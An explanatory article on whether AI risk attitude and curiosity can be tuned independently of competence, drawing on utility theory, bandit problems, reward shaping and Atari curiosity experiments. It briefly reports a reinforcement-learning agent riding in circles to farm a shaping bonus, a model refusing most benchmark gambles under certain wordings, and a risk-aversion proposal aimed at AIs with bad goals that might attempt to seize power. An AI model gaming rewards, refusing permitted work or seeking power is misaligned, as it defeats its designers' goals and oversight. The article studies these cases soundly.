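# Can an AI's curiosity and risk appetite be tuned independently of its competence?

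## What it would mean to set a disposition separately from ability

An AI system's competence is how well it does a task by some stated measure, such as a game score or the share of exam questions it gets right. Its dispositions, or traits, are its tendencies to act one way when it could equally well act another, such as exploring or keeping to what it knows, gambling or taking a safe sum, and answering or holding back. The question is whether developers can set each disposition separately without changing the system's competence, and whether a setting made in one situation holds in others.

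Suppose two systems are each offered a choice between 40 dollars for certain and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Both know the coin is fair and correctly calculate that the flip is worth 50 dollars on average. One takes the flip and the other takes the 40 dollars. Neither has made a mistake, and they might be equally good at probability. They differ in risk attitude, which is how an agent ranks a gamble against a sure amount when it knows the odds.

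The 40-dollar choice comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to take the sure money. The hope is that a risk-averse system with bad goals would prefer modest, reliable pay to a risky attempt at seizing power. The proposal also depends on such systems remaining about as useful as bolder ones, so training must be able to change their risk attitude without much reducing their ability.

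### Agents, rewards and language models

Some AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of scored trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a probability distribution over actions given the state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this factor as the value of time. It is already a setting for a disposition, roughly patience. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and at 0.99 it counts for about 90%.

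The standard objective has no such setting for risk. It averages returns, so a policy that earns 50 every time scores the same as one that earns 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. A designer who wants a risk-averse agent has to change the objective or the reward.

Curiosity, a drive to learn about the environment beyond what the immediate task reward calls for, usually needs an addition too. An agent that repeats whatever has paid so far may never find anything better. Many designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, typically for reaching an unfamiliar state or for predicting wrongly what would happen next:

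total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β is the exploration coefficient. When β is zero, the agent gives novelty no weight, and as β rises, the agent will give up more task reward to see something new.

Language models have no comparable number. Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal weights until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, targeted set of examples, or apply reinforcement learning with rewards for replies that people prefer or that a program can check. The result is still a policy, in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, but its traits are spread over billions of weights and nobody set them separately. Forethought describes one rough theory, in which pretraining gives the model a range of personas and later training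 shifts the balance among them. On that theory, training for risk aversion might also make the model timid or unambitious, if risk-averse personas tend to have those traits.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next as the model processes text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. Researchers can add a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour shifts.

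### Why a score can mix ability with disposition

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For an ability, the chance of success on a task only ever rises with the level of the ability:

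P(success) = σ(k(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level, b the difficulty of the task, k the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. With a disposition, too little and too much can both lead to failure, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one (and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1):

P(success) ∝ σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ))

Success is likely only while θ lies between the lower limit l and the upper limit u. One example offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless agent chooses the 1% chance of 500 dollars, and a timid one takes the certain 10. Both miss the best option, the 50% chance of 30 dollars, because of their attitude to risk rather than an error in arithmetic.

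On a task like that one, a change in risk attitude has to change the score, which complicates any claim that ability stayed the same. An experimenter who wants to know whether ability survived needs tasks on which a wide range of attitudes would do equally well. To measure the disposition itself, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that a wrong choice would mostly reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. They warn that many existing tests of tendencies mix in differences of ability or the effects of refusal policies.

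*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "competence" to mean having a capability and "performance" to mean showing it. Experiments measure only performance, so "competence" here means a measured score. This score can fall even when a model has forgotten nothing, since a model that starts declining hard questions on an exam will lose marks.

### Putting a number on risk attitude

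The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. It equals the gamble's average payoff for a risk-neutral agent, is lower for a risk-averse agent, and is higher for a risk-seeking agent. The amount by which a risk-averse agent's certainty equivalent falls below the average is the risk premium.

An experimenter can measure a model's risk premium by varying the sure amount. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had language models choose between an even chance of 20 play tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15. They made each offer 50 times, fitted a curve to the share of sure choices, and found the amount at which that share crossed one half. A risk-neutral model switches at 10, the gamble's expected value, so a model that switches at 8 has a risk premium of 2.

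To predict choices across many gambles, one needs a rule connecting them. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is a common one, and some researchers use it as a training target for language models. It gives an amount x the utility

u(x) = −exp(−ax)

where a larger a means more aversion. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is then

CE = −(1/a) × ln(average of exp(−aX))

If a is 0.01 per dollar and a gamble has an even chance of paying 100 dollars or nothing, the average of exp(−0.01X) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.684. Its natural logarithm is −0.38, and multiplying by −100 gives 38 dollars. The gamble's average is 50 dollars, so the risk premium is 12. This agent takes a sure 40 dollars over the gamble but turns down a sure 37.

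Now give the same agent a 75% chance of 600 dollars. The average of the exponentials comes to about 0.252 and the certainty equivalent to about 138 dollars. That is far below the gamble's mean of 450, but the agent will still gamble if the alternative is a sure 5 dollars, or a sure 100. Other values of a give different prices for the same two gambles:

| Coefficient a (per dollar) | Value of a 50% chance of 100 dollars | Value of a 75% chance of 600 dollars |
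|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 450 |
| 0.001 | 49 | 413 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 14 |

Nothing in the table depends on how much the agent knows about the odds, so in theory risk attitude is a separate setting.

A CARA agent does not become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, because adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The utility also has a ceiling. With a at 0.01, a 75% chance of any prize, however large, is worth less than 139 dollars, and raising the prize from 600 dollars to a billion adds less than one dollar to that value.

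The coefficient combines dislike of risk with how much a person values larger sums of money, which Mikaelson and colleagues keep separate in principle. Someone who takes a small sure sum over a slim chance of a fortune may dislike risk or may have no use for a fortune, and a list of choices between sums of money does not show which.

### Confidence, curiosity and the ambiguity of caution

Confidence is the probability a system assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to its answer being right. Calibration is how closely that probability matches how often the system is right. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but one gives its confidence as 70% throughout and the other as 95%. They are equally competent, but only the first is calibrated. Confidence differs from risk attitude because the facts determine its correct value, whereas no fact makes 0.01, for example, the right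 coefficient of risk aversion.

Curiosity is harder to measure in a language model than in an agent with an exploration coefficient, so researchers mostly count questions. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) uses a "curiosity rate", which records whether a reply contains at least one information-seeking question. A reply that expresses interest but only states facts does not count. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard. It excludes questions that only move a task along, such as which format the user would like, and counts those that probe reasons, assumptions, alternatives or gaps in knowledge. By that standard, 17 to 28% of the questions in four collections of conversations were curious, though people had written the assistant's side in one of the four.

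Borah and colleagues present this as a measure of behaviour and make no claim about an inner state. The behaviour it measures also differs from exploration. "What assumptions are you making?" may be a good question for a user, but a model can ask it without learning anything it later uses. A setting that produces more such questions does not by itself make an agent investigate its environment more.

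Caution causes the most trouble. It covers refusing, asking first, abstaining and taking the safer course, and at least three different things can produce it. Imagine a quiz that gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a pass. Three systems all pass on the same question:

- One correctly puts its chance of being right at 60%. A risk-neutral system would answer, since the expected gain is 0.2 points. This one has a CARA coefficient of 0.5 per point, which makes the attempt worth slightly less than nothing.
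- Another is risk-neutral but wrongly puts its chance at 40%, so it expects to lose by answering.
- The last is 90% sure of its answer and follows a rule against answering questions on that subject.

Counting passes cannot distinguish these systems, but changing the quiz can. If wrong answers are no longer penalized, the underconfident and risk-averse systems answer, while the rule-follower still passes. If the penalty stays and the examiner tells each system its true odds of being right, the underconfident system answers and the risk-averse one does not. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accordingly use separate scales for risk aversion and for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one does not know about.

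Mikaelson and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on their gambles but left it out of their main analysis because it refused so many calls. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of calls when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first. Neither the average nor the spread of the gambles' outcomes explained the pattern. A model that refused because it disliked risk should refuse more often when the risk is larger, so these refusals look more like a reaction to wording, possibly by a safety filter.

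The difference between a preference and a rule also matters for training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a standing preference about resources with an instruction to choose the safer option in every risky decision. A system with only the instruction would take a sure 5 dollars over the gamble that the CARA agent values at 138 dollars.

### Four tests of an independent setting

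A setting controls a disposition independently if it changes that disposition without changing competence or other dispositions, and if the effect carries over to new situations.

Changing the trait is often the easy part. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve language models written instructions at seven levels, from extreme risk-seeking to extreme risk aversion, and measured the resulting risk attitudes. In eleven of the models, the measured level correlated with the instructed one at 0.90 or higher; in the other, a small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.41. This is good evidence that instructions change risk attitude on simple questions, but it does not show whether the other three tests are met.

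Competence needs to be measured separately, because a loss of ability can look like a change in disposition. For example, a model that has become worse at multiplying may take the sure sum more often only because it can no longer calculate that the gamble has a higher expected value.

One kind of off-target effect is a change in another disposition, which goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. Romero and colleagues provide scales for 28 traits, including risk aversion and intrinsic motivation, and wrote each question to be sensitive to only one trait. However, separate scales do not show that the traits change separately in a real system. They report checking whether a second language model could read each question and recover the range of trait levels that the question's writer had intended. The model recovered the exact range for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both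 ends for 83.2%. They did not use this check to estimate any system's traits.

A disposition transfers when it persists in situations unlike those used to set it. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability, where a disposition stays the same under irrelevant changes such as the order of the options, from consistency, where it stays the same under larger changes such as who receives the money. Instability is nearly always a defect, but inconsistency may not be, since a user could reasonably want more caution with a pension than with pocket money.

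A fixed attitude to risk can also look like a changing one. Forethought gives the example of an agent with a CARA coefficient of 0.000001, which is roughly indifferent between a sure 1,000 dollars and an even chance of 2,001. The same agent would take a sure 700,000 dollars over an even chance of any fortune, however large. It looks nearly risk-neutral in the first choice and cautious in the second, though its coefficient is the same in both. The test is whether the attitude measured in one setting predicts the choices made in another.

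A control can pass some of these tests and fail others. An instruction to always take the sure sum changes a model's choices and probably leaves its exam scores alone, but it leads to the wrong choice when the sure sum is tiny. Training can fail a different test. Dhoot and colleagues trained language models to be more risk-averse, and average scores on a general-knowledge exam stayed within 0.015 of their starting values, but the models' preference for immediate reward also rose.

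## What theory says about separating curiosity and risk attitude from ability

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, separates an agent's beliefs from its preferences. The beliefs are probabilities for each outcome, and the preferences are a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent picks the option with the highest sum of utilities, each weighted by its probability. Evidence about a coin can show that the agent's probability of heads was wrong, but it can't show that the agent wants money in the wrong way. Because risk attitude is part of the utility function, it can vary while knowledge stays the same.

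In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose choices obey four axioms behaves as though it maximizes the expected value of some utility function (recounted in Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018, *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). The axioms do not determine the shape of that function.

### Two ways to build in a risk attitude

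One way to change an agent's risk attitude is to change the curvature of its utility function. If utility rises linearly with money, the agent is risk-neutral. If the curve flattens as money grows, the agent is risk-averse, and if it steepens, the agent is risk-seeking. For example, suppose the CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.01 must choose between a sure 40 dollars and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing. Its utility rises by 0.33 between 0 and 40 dollars but by only 0.30 between 40 and 100. The agent keeps the 40 because the flip is as likely to lose it 0.33 in utility as to gain it 0.30.

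In 1964 the statistician John Pratt proposed measuring the bend at any amount x by

−u″(x) / u′(x)

which is how fast the slope of the curve falls, relative to the slope itself. For a CARA agent this equals a at every x. When the stakes are small, the risk premium is roughly half of this number times the variance of the gamble. The flip for 100 dollars has a variance of 2,500, so an agent with a coefficient of 0.001 should ask for a premium of about 1.25 dollars.

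The economist Menahem Yaari proposed another way in 1987. His agent has straight-line utility but reweights the probabilities before averaging. Suppose it treats a chance p of winning a prize as if it were p to the power 1.4. An even chance then counts as 0.38, and the flip for 100 dollars is worth 38 dollars, the same price that the CARA agent gives. On larger prizes the two agents come apart:

| Gamble | Average payoff | Value with curved utility (CARA, a = 0.01) | Value with reweighted probabilities |
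|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100 dollars | 50 | 38 | 38 |
| 75% chance of 600 dollars | 450 | 138 | 401 |
| 50% chance of 1,000 dollars | 500 | 69 | 379 |

Dabney and colleagues call the two approaches fundamentally equivalent. The approaches are mathematically parallel, but the table shows that the two agents behave the same on the 100-dollar flip and differently at higher stakes. An experimenter who tested them only on that flip would badly mispredict one of them when the stakes rose.

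Expected utility and Yaari's theory also rest on different axioms. Expected utility requires independence, which means that an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a lottery between X and some third outcome to the same lottery with Y in place of X. People often violate independence, as in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each option, so no utility function fits both choices. Yaari's theory allows both because it replaces independence with an axiom about combining the amounts paid. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023)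 shows a drawback in longer tasks, where picking the option with the best reweighted value at each step does not always give the best reweighted value overall.

A second bet can distinguish reweighting a probability from getting it wrong. An agent that believed heads had a 38% chance would pay up to 38 dollars for a bet on heads and up to 62 dollars for the same bet on tails. Yaari's agent would pay up to 38 dollars for either bet, and would correctly report that each side comes up half the time.

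### How caution can look like incompetence

An agent that takes a sure 40 dollars over a coin flip worth 50 dollars on average gives up an average of 10 dollars each time. Over 100 such offers, it collects 4,000 dollars while a risk-neutral agent expects 5,000, so it scores 20% lower on a test of average payoff. A risk-neutral agent that miscalculated the flip's value as 35 dollars would also take the sure 40 dollars and get the same score.

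The loss also persists when the risk is spread over many gambles. Suppose the agent must choose once between a sure 4,000 dollars and the total from 100 separate flips. The total averages 5,000 dollars and has less than a 2% chance of falling below 4,000. The CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.01 still takes the 4,000, because it values a bundle of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values, or about 3,800. Many people would call this foolish, and it may be a poor attitude to give an AI, but the agent can know all these figures and still make the same choice.

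An examiner could instead score each agent by its own utility function, but would have to know that function in advance. It is easier to offer two bets on a coin flip, one of which pays more whichever way the coin lands. For example, whatever its attitude to risk, an agent that wants more money should prefer a bet that pays $100 on heads and $20 on tails to one that pays $90 on heads and $10 on tails, so an agent that picks the second bet has misunderstood something.

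### Why curiosity is different

Exploring is also a kind of gamble, but an agent's beliefs and goals determine how much it should explore. The usual model is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machine arms with unknown payouts. Each pull earns a reward and provides information about that arm.

In a bandit problem with two arms, one arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The other is equally likely to always give 1 or always give 0, and a single pull reveals which.

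- With one pull left, the known arm pays 0.6 and the unknown arm pays 0.5 on average. The agent should take the known arm.
- With two pulls left, taking the known arm twice pays 1.2. Trying the unknown arm first pays 0.5 on average. Half the time the agent then stays with an arm that pays 1, and half the time it goes back for 0.6, which adds 0.8 on average. The total is 1.3, so it should explore.

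This calculation assumes no preference for novelty. The agent explores because the information helps it choose the next pull, so it stops exploring on the last pull.

A curiosity bonus of 0.2 for pulling the unknown arm raises that arm's apparent value on the last pull from 0.5 to 0.7. The agent therefore chooses it over the other arm's 0.6 and loses 0.1 on average. A bonus below 0.1 would have done no harm here, but that limit depends on the other arm's average reward.

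To see how the value of exploring changes with time, suppose the known arm pays λ and there are n pulls left. Trying the unknown arm first earns n half the time and λ(n − 1) the other half. Staying with the known arm earns λn. The two are equal when λ = n/(n + 1):

| Pulls left | Pay at which the known arm is just as good | Amount above the unknown arm's average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
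| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The last column gives the bonus that would make an agent that considers only the next pull behave correctly. This bonus changes with the number of pulls left, so no fixed bonus is right throughout. The prior also affects when exploring is worthwhile. If only one unknown arm in five were good, exploring would beat a sure 0.6 only with at least seven pulls left.

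The break-even pay is an index for the unknown arm, and it depends only on the rounds remaining and the agent's current beliefs about that arm. When one arm is known and the number of rounds is fixed, the best strategy is to pull the unknown arm as long as its index exceeds the known arm's pay. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits this result to Bradt and colleagues in 1956.

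John Gittins extended the idea in the 1970s to any number of unknown arms, provided that the arms are independent, the game never ends and the discount factor is constant. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* defines an arm's Gittins index as the known reward per pull that would leave the agent indifferent between an arm with that reward and the unknown arm. The best strategy is always to pull the arm with the highest index. In one of Weber's examples, a doctor chooses between two drugs, with a discount factor of 0.9. The drug with the lower estimated success rate has had fewer trials, and its index is slightly higher, at 0.5163 against 0.5156, so the doctor should try it next.

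For the arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0, the Gittins index is 1/(2 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the index rises from 0.67 when γ is 0.5 to 0.91 when γ is 0.9. A designer can therefore make an ideal agent explore more by raising γ, which makes it more patient, but this will also change its choices in tasks with nothing to explore.

Exploring well can also take some skill. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which an agent already holds an offer worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. One box has a 50% chance of containing 14 and the other a 20% chance of containing 18, and both are otherwise empty. The agent may open both but can keep only the best thing it finds. If it could open only one box, the 14 box would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. With both available, opening the 18 box first has an expected total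 value of 11.4, against 11.3 for opening the 14 box first. The Gittins indices, 13 for the 18 box and 12 for the 14 box, give the correct order directly. An agent that opens the 18 box first might look risk-seeking to an observer when it has only planned one step further ahead.

Risk attitude also affects exploration. In the two-arm example with two pulls left, exploring yields a total of either 2 or 0.6, while the known arm yields a sure 1.2. A CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.5 values exploring at 1.18, so it never tries the unknown arm, though it would with three pulls left. Even in an ideal agent, then, a designer who raises risk aversion will sometimes reduce exploration without changing any curiosity setting.

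### What a curiosity bonus is for

The solutions above apply to few real tasks. Scully and Terenin note that the index can stop being optimal when the boxes' contents are correlated or when the agent may take a box unopened. Duff and Barto point out in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that working out the optimal way to learn generally takes too much computation to be practical. Designers add curiosity bonuses partly because their agents cannot do this calculation.

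*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) makes this precise by treating learning as a planning problem. The agent's state includes everything it has observed so far, and an ideal agent plans how its knowledge will grow. The value of a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is how much its observations have added to that. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value of information because it leaves less of the maze to search. Common learning algorithms do not account for this value, but a reward bonus can supply it.

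Curiosity bonuses fail when they reward a poor measure of useful information. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching a television that shows random images, because it can never learn to predict them, even though they teach it nothing. Rewarding accurate prediction instead may lead the agent to stare at a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

On this account, the exploration coefficient is partly a correction for weak planning. The same increase could help an agent that undervalues information and hurt one that already values it properly. A higher score at a higher coefficient therefore doesn't show that curiosity and competence are separate, since the bonus may have compensated for the agent's weak planning.

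### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Some bonuses provably cannot change which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) slides illustrate the problem that led to this result with a bicycle-riding agent that receives a reward of −1 for every step and 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. The agent can now earn more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal, because it collects the bonus again on each lap. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported this behaviour in an experiment, where their agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

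Ng, Harada and Russell solved the problem in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and make the bonus for moving from s to the next state s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving towards the goal now earns a bonus and moving away costs one, so (with no discounting) a full circle earns nothing. The theorem is that adding such a bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

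The proof adds up the bonuses along a path. Over three steps, with later bonuses discounted in the usual way, they come to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel. Over a very long path, the term for the final state shrinks toward zero, leaving only −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking and near-optimal ones remain near-optimal.

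The result also runs the other way. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper, any other kind of added reward may make the best policy worse unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also safe.)

A designer can strengthen or weaken this curiosity bonus by multiplying Φ by any coefficient, without changing which policies are best. A fully trained agent therefore has the same set of best policies to choose from whatever the coefficient, and the bonus affects only how the agent reaches one of them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with this kind of bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. If curiosity means a lasting tendency to pass up reward in order to learn,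 potential-based shaping does not produce it.

Most curiosity bonuses do not have this form. A reward for novelty depends on what the agent has seen before, and a reward for prediction error depends on a predictor that is still learning, so neither is a fixed function of two neighbouring states. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, states that such rewards may change the optimal policy but cites many experiments in which they helped agents explore and find better policies.

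*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) traces two decades of attempts to extend the guarantee. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko allowed the potential to change over time. In 2017, Grzes set the final potential to zero for tasks that end, because an agent could otherwise gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. A 2015 method was meant to convert arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones, but Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that it protected only the first action on a path. Their replacement fades the bonus to zero during training.

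Forbes and colleagues convert curiosity rewards into a form that doesn't change which policy is optimal. The agent collects its intrinsic reward as usual, and on the last step of each episode the algorithm subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. In the two-arm example, the algorithm would immediately subtract the 0.2 earned by pulling the unknown arm on the last pull, so the agent would correctly choose the known arm. The proof requires that the intrinsic reward not depend on the agent's future actions. Prediction error meets this condition, as does random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. Empowerment, which rewards states from which the agent's actions strongly influence what happens later, generally does not.

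Forbes and colleagues deliberately delay taking back the curiosity bonus so that the agent can't easily discover that curiosity brings no net reward. An agent that saw this immediately would get no help from the bonus. The bonus therefore helps an agent that is still learning, although the guarantee applies to one that has learned perfectly.

Lidayan and colleagues argue that a bonus for information should not be cancelled at the end of an episode, because the information can still be useful afterwards. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed throughout training. They prove that only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to leave the ideal learning strategy, including its exploration, unchanged in every task. For an ordinary agent learning a single policy, they show that a potential is safe in the long run if it never falls and cannot rise forever, because once it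 stops rising it gives no policy an advantage.

One experiment tested this on a task with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding one. It lost no task reward because its curiosity ran out. When the bonus was instead for variety in the last ten pulls, the agent's curiosity lasted, and it got less task reward because it kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

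### The orthogonality thesis

The broadest claim that ability and motivation can vary separately comes from philosophy. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so an extremely capable system could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

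Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals. An intelligent system with a strong preference for being stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

The main objection is that some beliefs might motivate by themselves. If moral truths exist and anyone who grasps them must want to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with certain goals whatever its designers intended. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that this would rule out a large part of Bostrom's plane. Bostrom replies that the objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate without a desire. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom adds, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral ones, or it might be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths.

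Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner.

The reply about overriding desires is open to doubt. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, points out that the reply relies on final goals that are both overwhelming and stable, and that Bostrom claims only that a system could have such goals. One could also object that intelligence and desire cannot be wholly separate, because planning already involves wanting something. That seems right, but it shows only that a planner needs some goal, and does not limit which one.

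The moral objection is weak for risk attitude, since no fact makes one coefficient of risk aversion the right one. Curiosity fits the thesis less well. An agent could value novelty for its own sake to any degree, but a capable agent that doesn't value it at all will still explore whenever the information is useful enough to justify the effort. Bostrom argues in the same paper that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, and gathering useful information is plausibly one of them. A designer can therefore remove an agent's taste for novelty and still have an agent that investigates a great deal.

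The thesis is also about which agents could exist. *Arguing Orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version, closer to engineering, which holds that if people can build AI systems as intelligent as humans, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. Even this version does not imply that a particular training method can change one disposition in an existing model without changing the rest. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence.

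## Agents built with an adjustable curiosity setting

Many game-playing agents have an explicit curiosity setting, the exploration coefficient β, which sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Researchers can change β and measure the effect on competence. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022 and uses Atari games, with the game score as the measure of competence. The usual curiosity bonuses lack the potential-based form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so only experiments can show whether β affects competence.

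### Rewarding prediction errors

One way to compute an intrinsic reward is to measure how badly the agent predicts what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this procedure at every step of a game:

1. One network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, called features.
2. Another network predicts the features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action.
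3. The agent acts, and the next screen appears.
4. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.

If the network predicts (2, 5) and the actual features are (3, 7), the reward is 1 + 4 = 5. The network then trains on the actual features. If it predicts (2.9, 6.8) the next time, the reward is only 0.05, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere less familiar.

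The choice of features matters a great deal. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. A network with fixed random weights gave surprisingly good features. Burda and colleagues also tried inverse-dynamics features, which come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive screens. These features should capture what the agent can affect and leave out the rest.

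To see what curiosity does by itself, the researchers trained agents without any task reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, since an agent could learn a lot about the task from trying to stay alive. With inverse-dynamics features, the curious agent still outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks for points, the agent learned to hit more bricks because doing so produces more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. It also learned to avoid losing, because losing brings back the familiar starting wall. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent given extensive training discovered 11 levels.

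These scores depend on how people design games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange levels so that players see new things as they progress, which would mean that seeking novelty also raises the score. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, however, the curious agent did worse than random play. The experiment shows that curiosity alone can produce skill, but it had no adjustable curiosity coefficient, so it can't show whether curiosity and skill vary separately.

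The researchers also moved Mario agents to new levels, where they continued training on curiosity alone. Experience on the first level helped agents on another daytime level whichever features they used, but on a level with night-time colours it helped only those using inverse-dynamics features. The reward for curiosity was the same throughout, so the benefit came from the skill at playing that agents had already gained.

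### The noisy television

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for their prediction errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that it was soon known that such agents can get stuck watching random images. His early remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time, because errors from pure noise never shrink. That approach takes a lot of computation at scale.

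Inverse-dynamics features should ignore a television that changes by itself, but they fail to do so if the agent can change the channel. Burda and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. Without curiosity, the agent never found the goal, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

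Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that does not require predicting the future. A target network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers by training on the screens the agent has visited. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's error, which is small for familiar screens and usually large for new ones. Because the target always gives the same output for the same screen, the predictor can in principle learn the right answer even where the next event in the game is random.

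An agent with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards can lie hundreds of actions apart. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a bonus, and an average human scores 4,753. An agent with the older kind of bonus, which rewards it for failing to predict the next screen, averaged 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

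*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the target's fixed output with samples from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent. How much any bonus helps depends on the learning algorithm it is paired with. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same stronger learning algorithm and tuned each on *Montezuma's Revenge*. All of them scored higher than in their original papers, and an older bonus based on estimated visit counts matched the recent ones.

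### Curiosity that looks like a taste for danger

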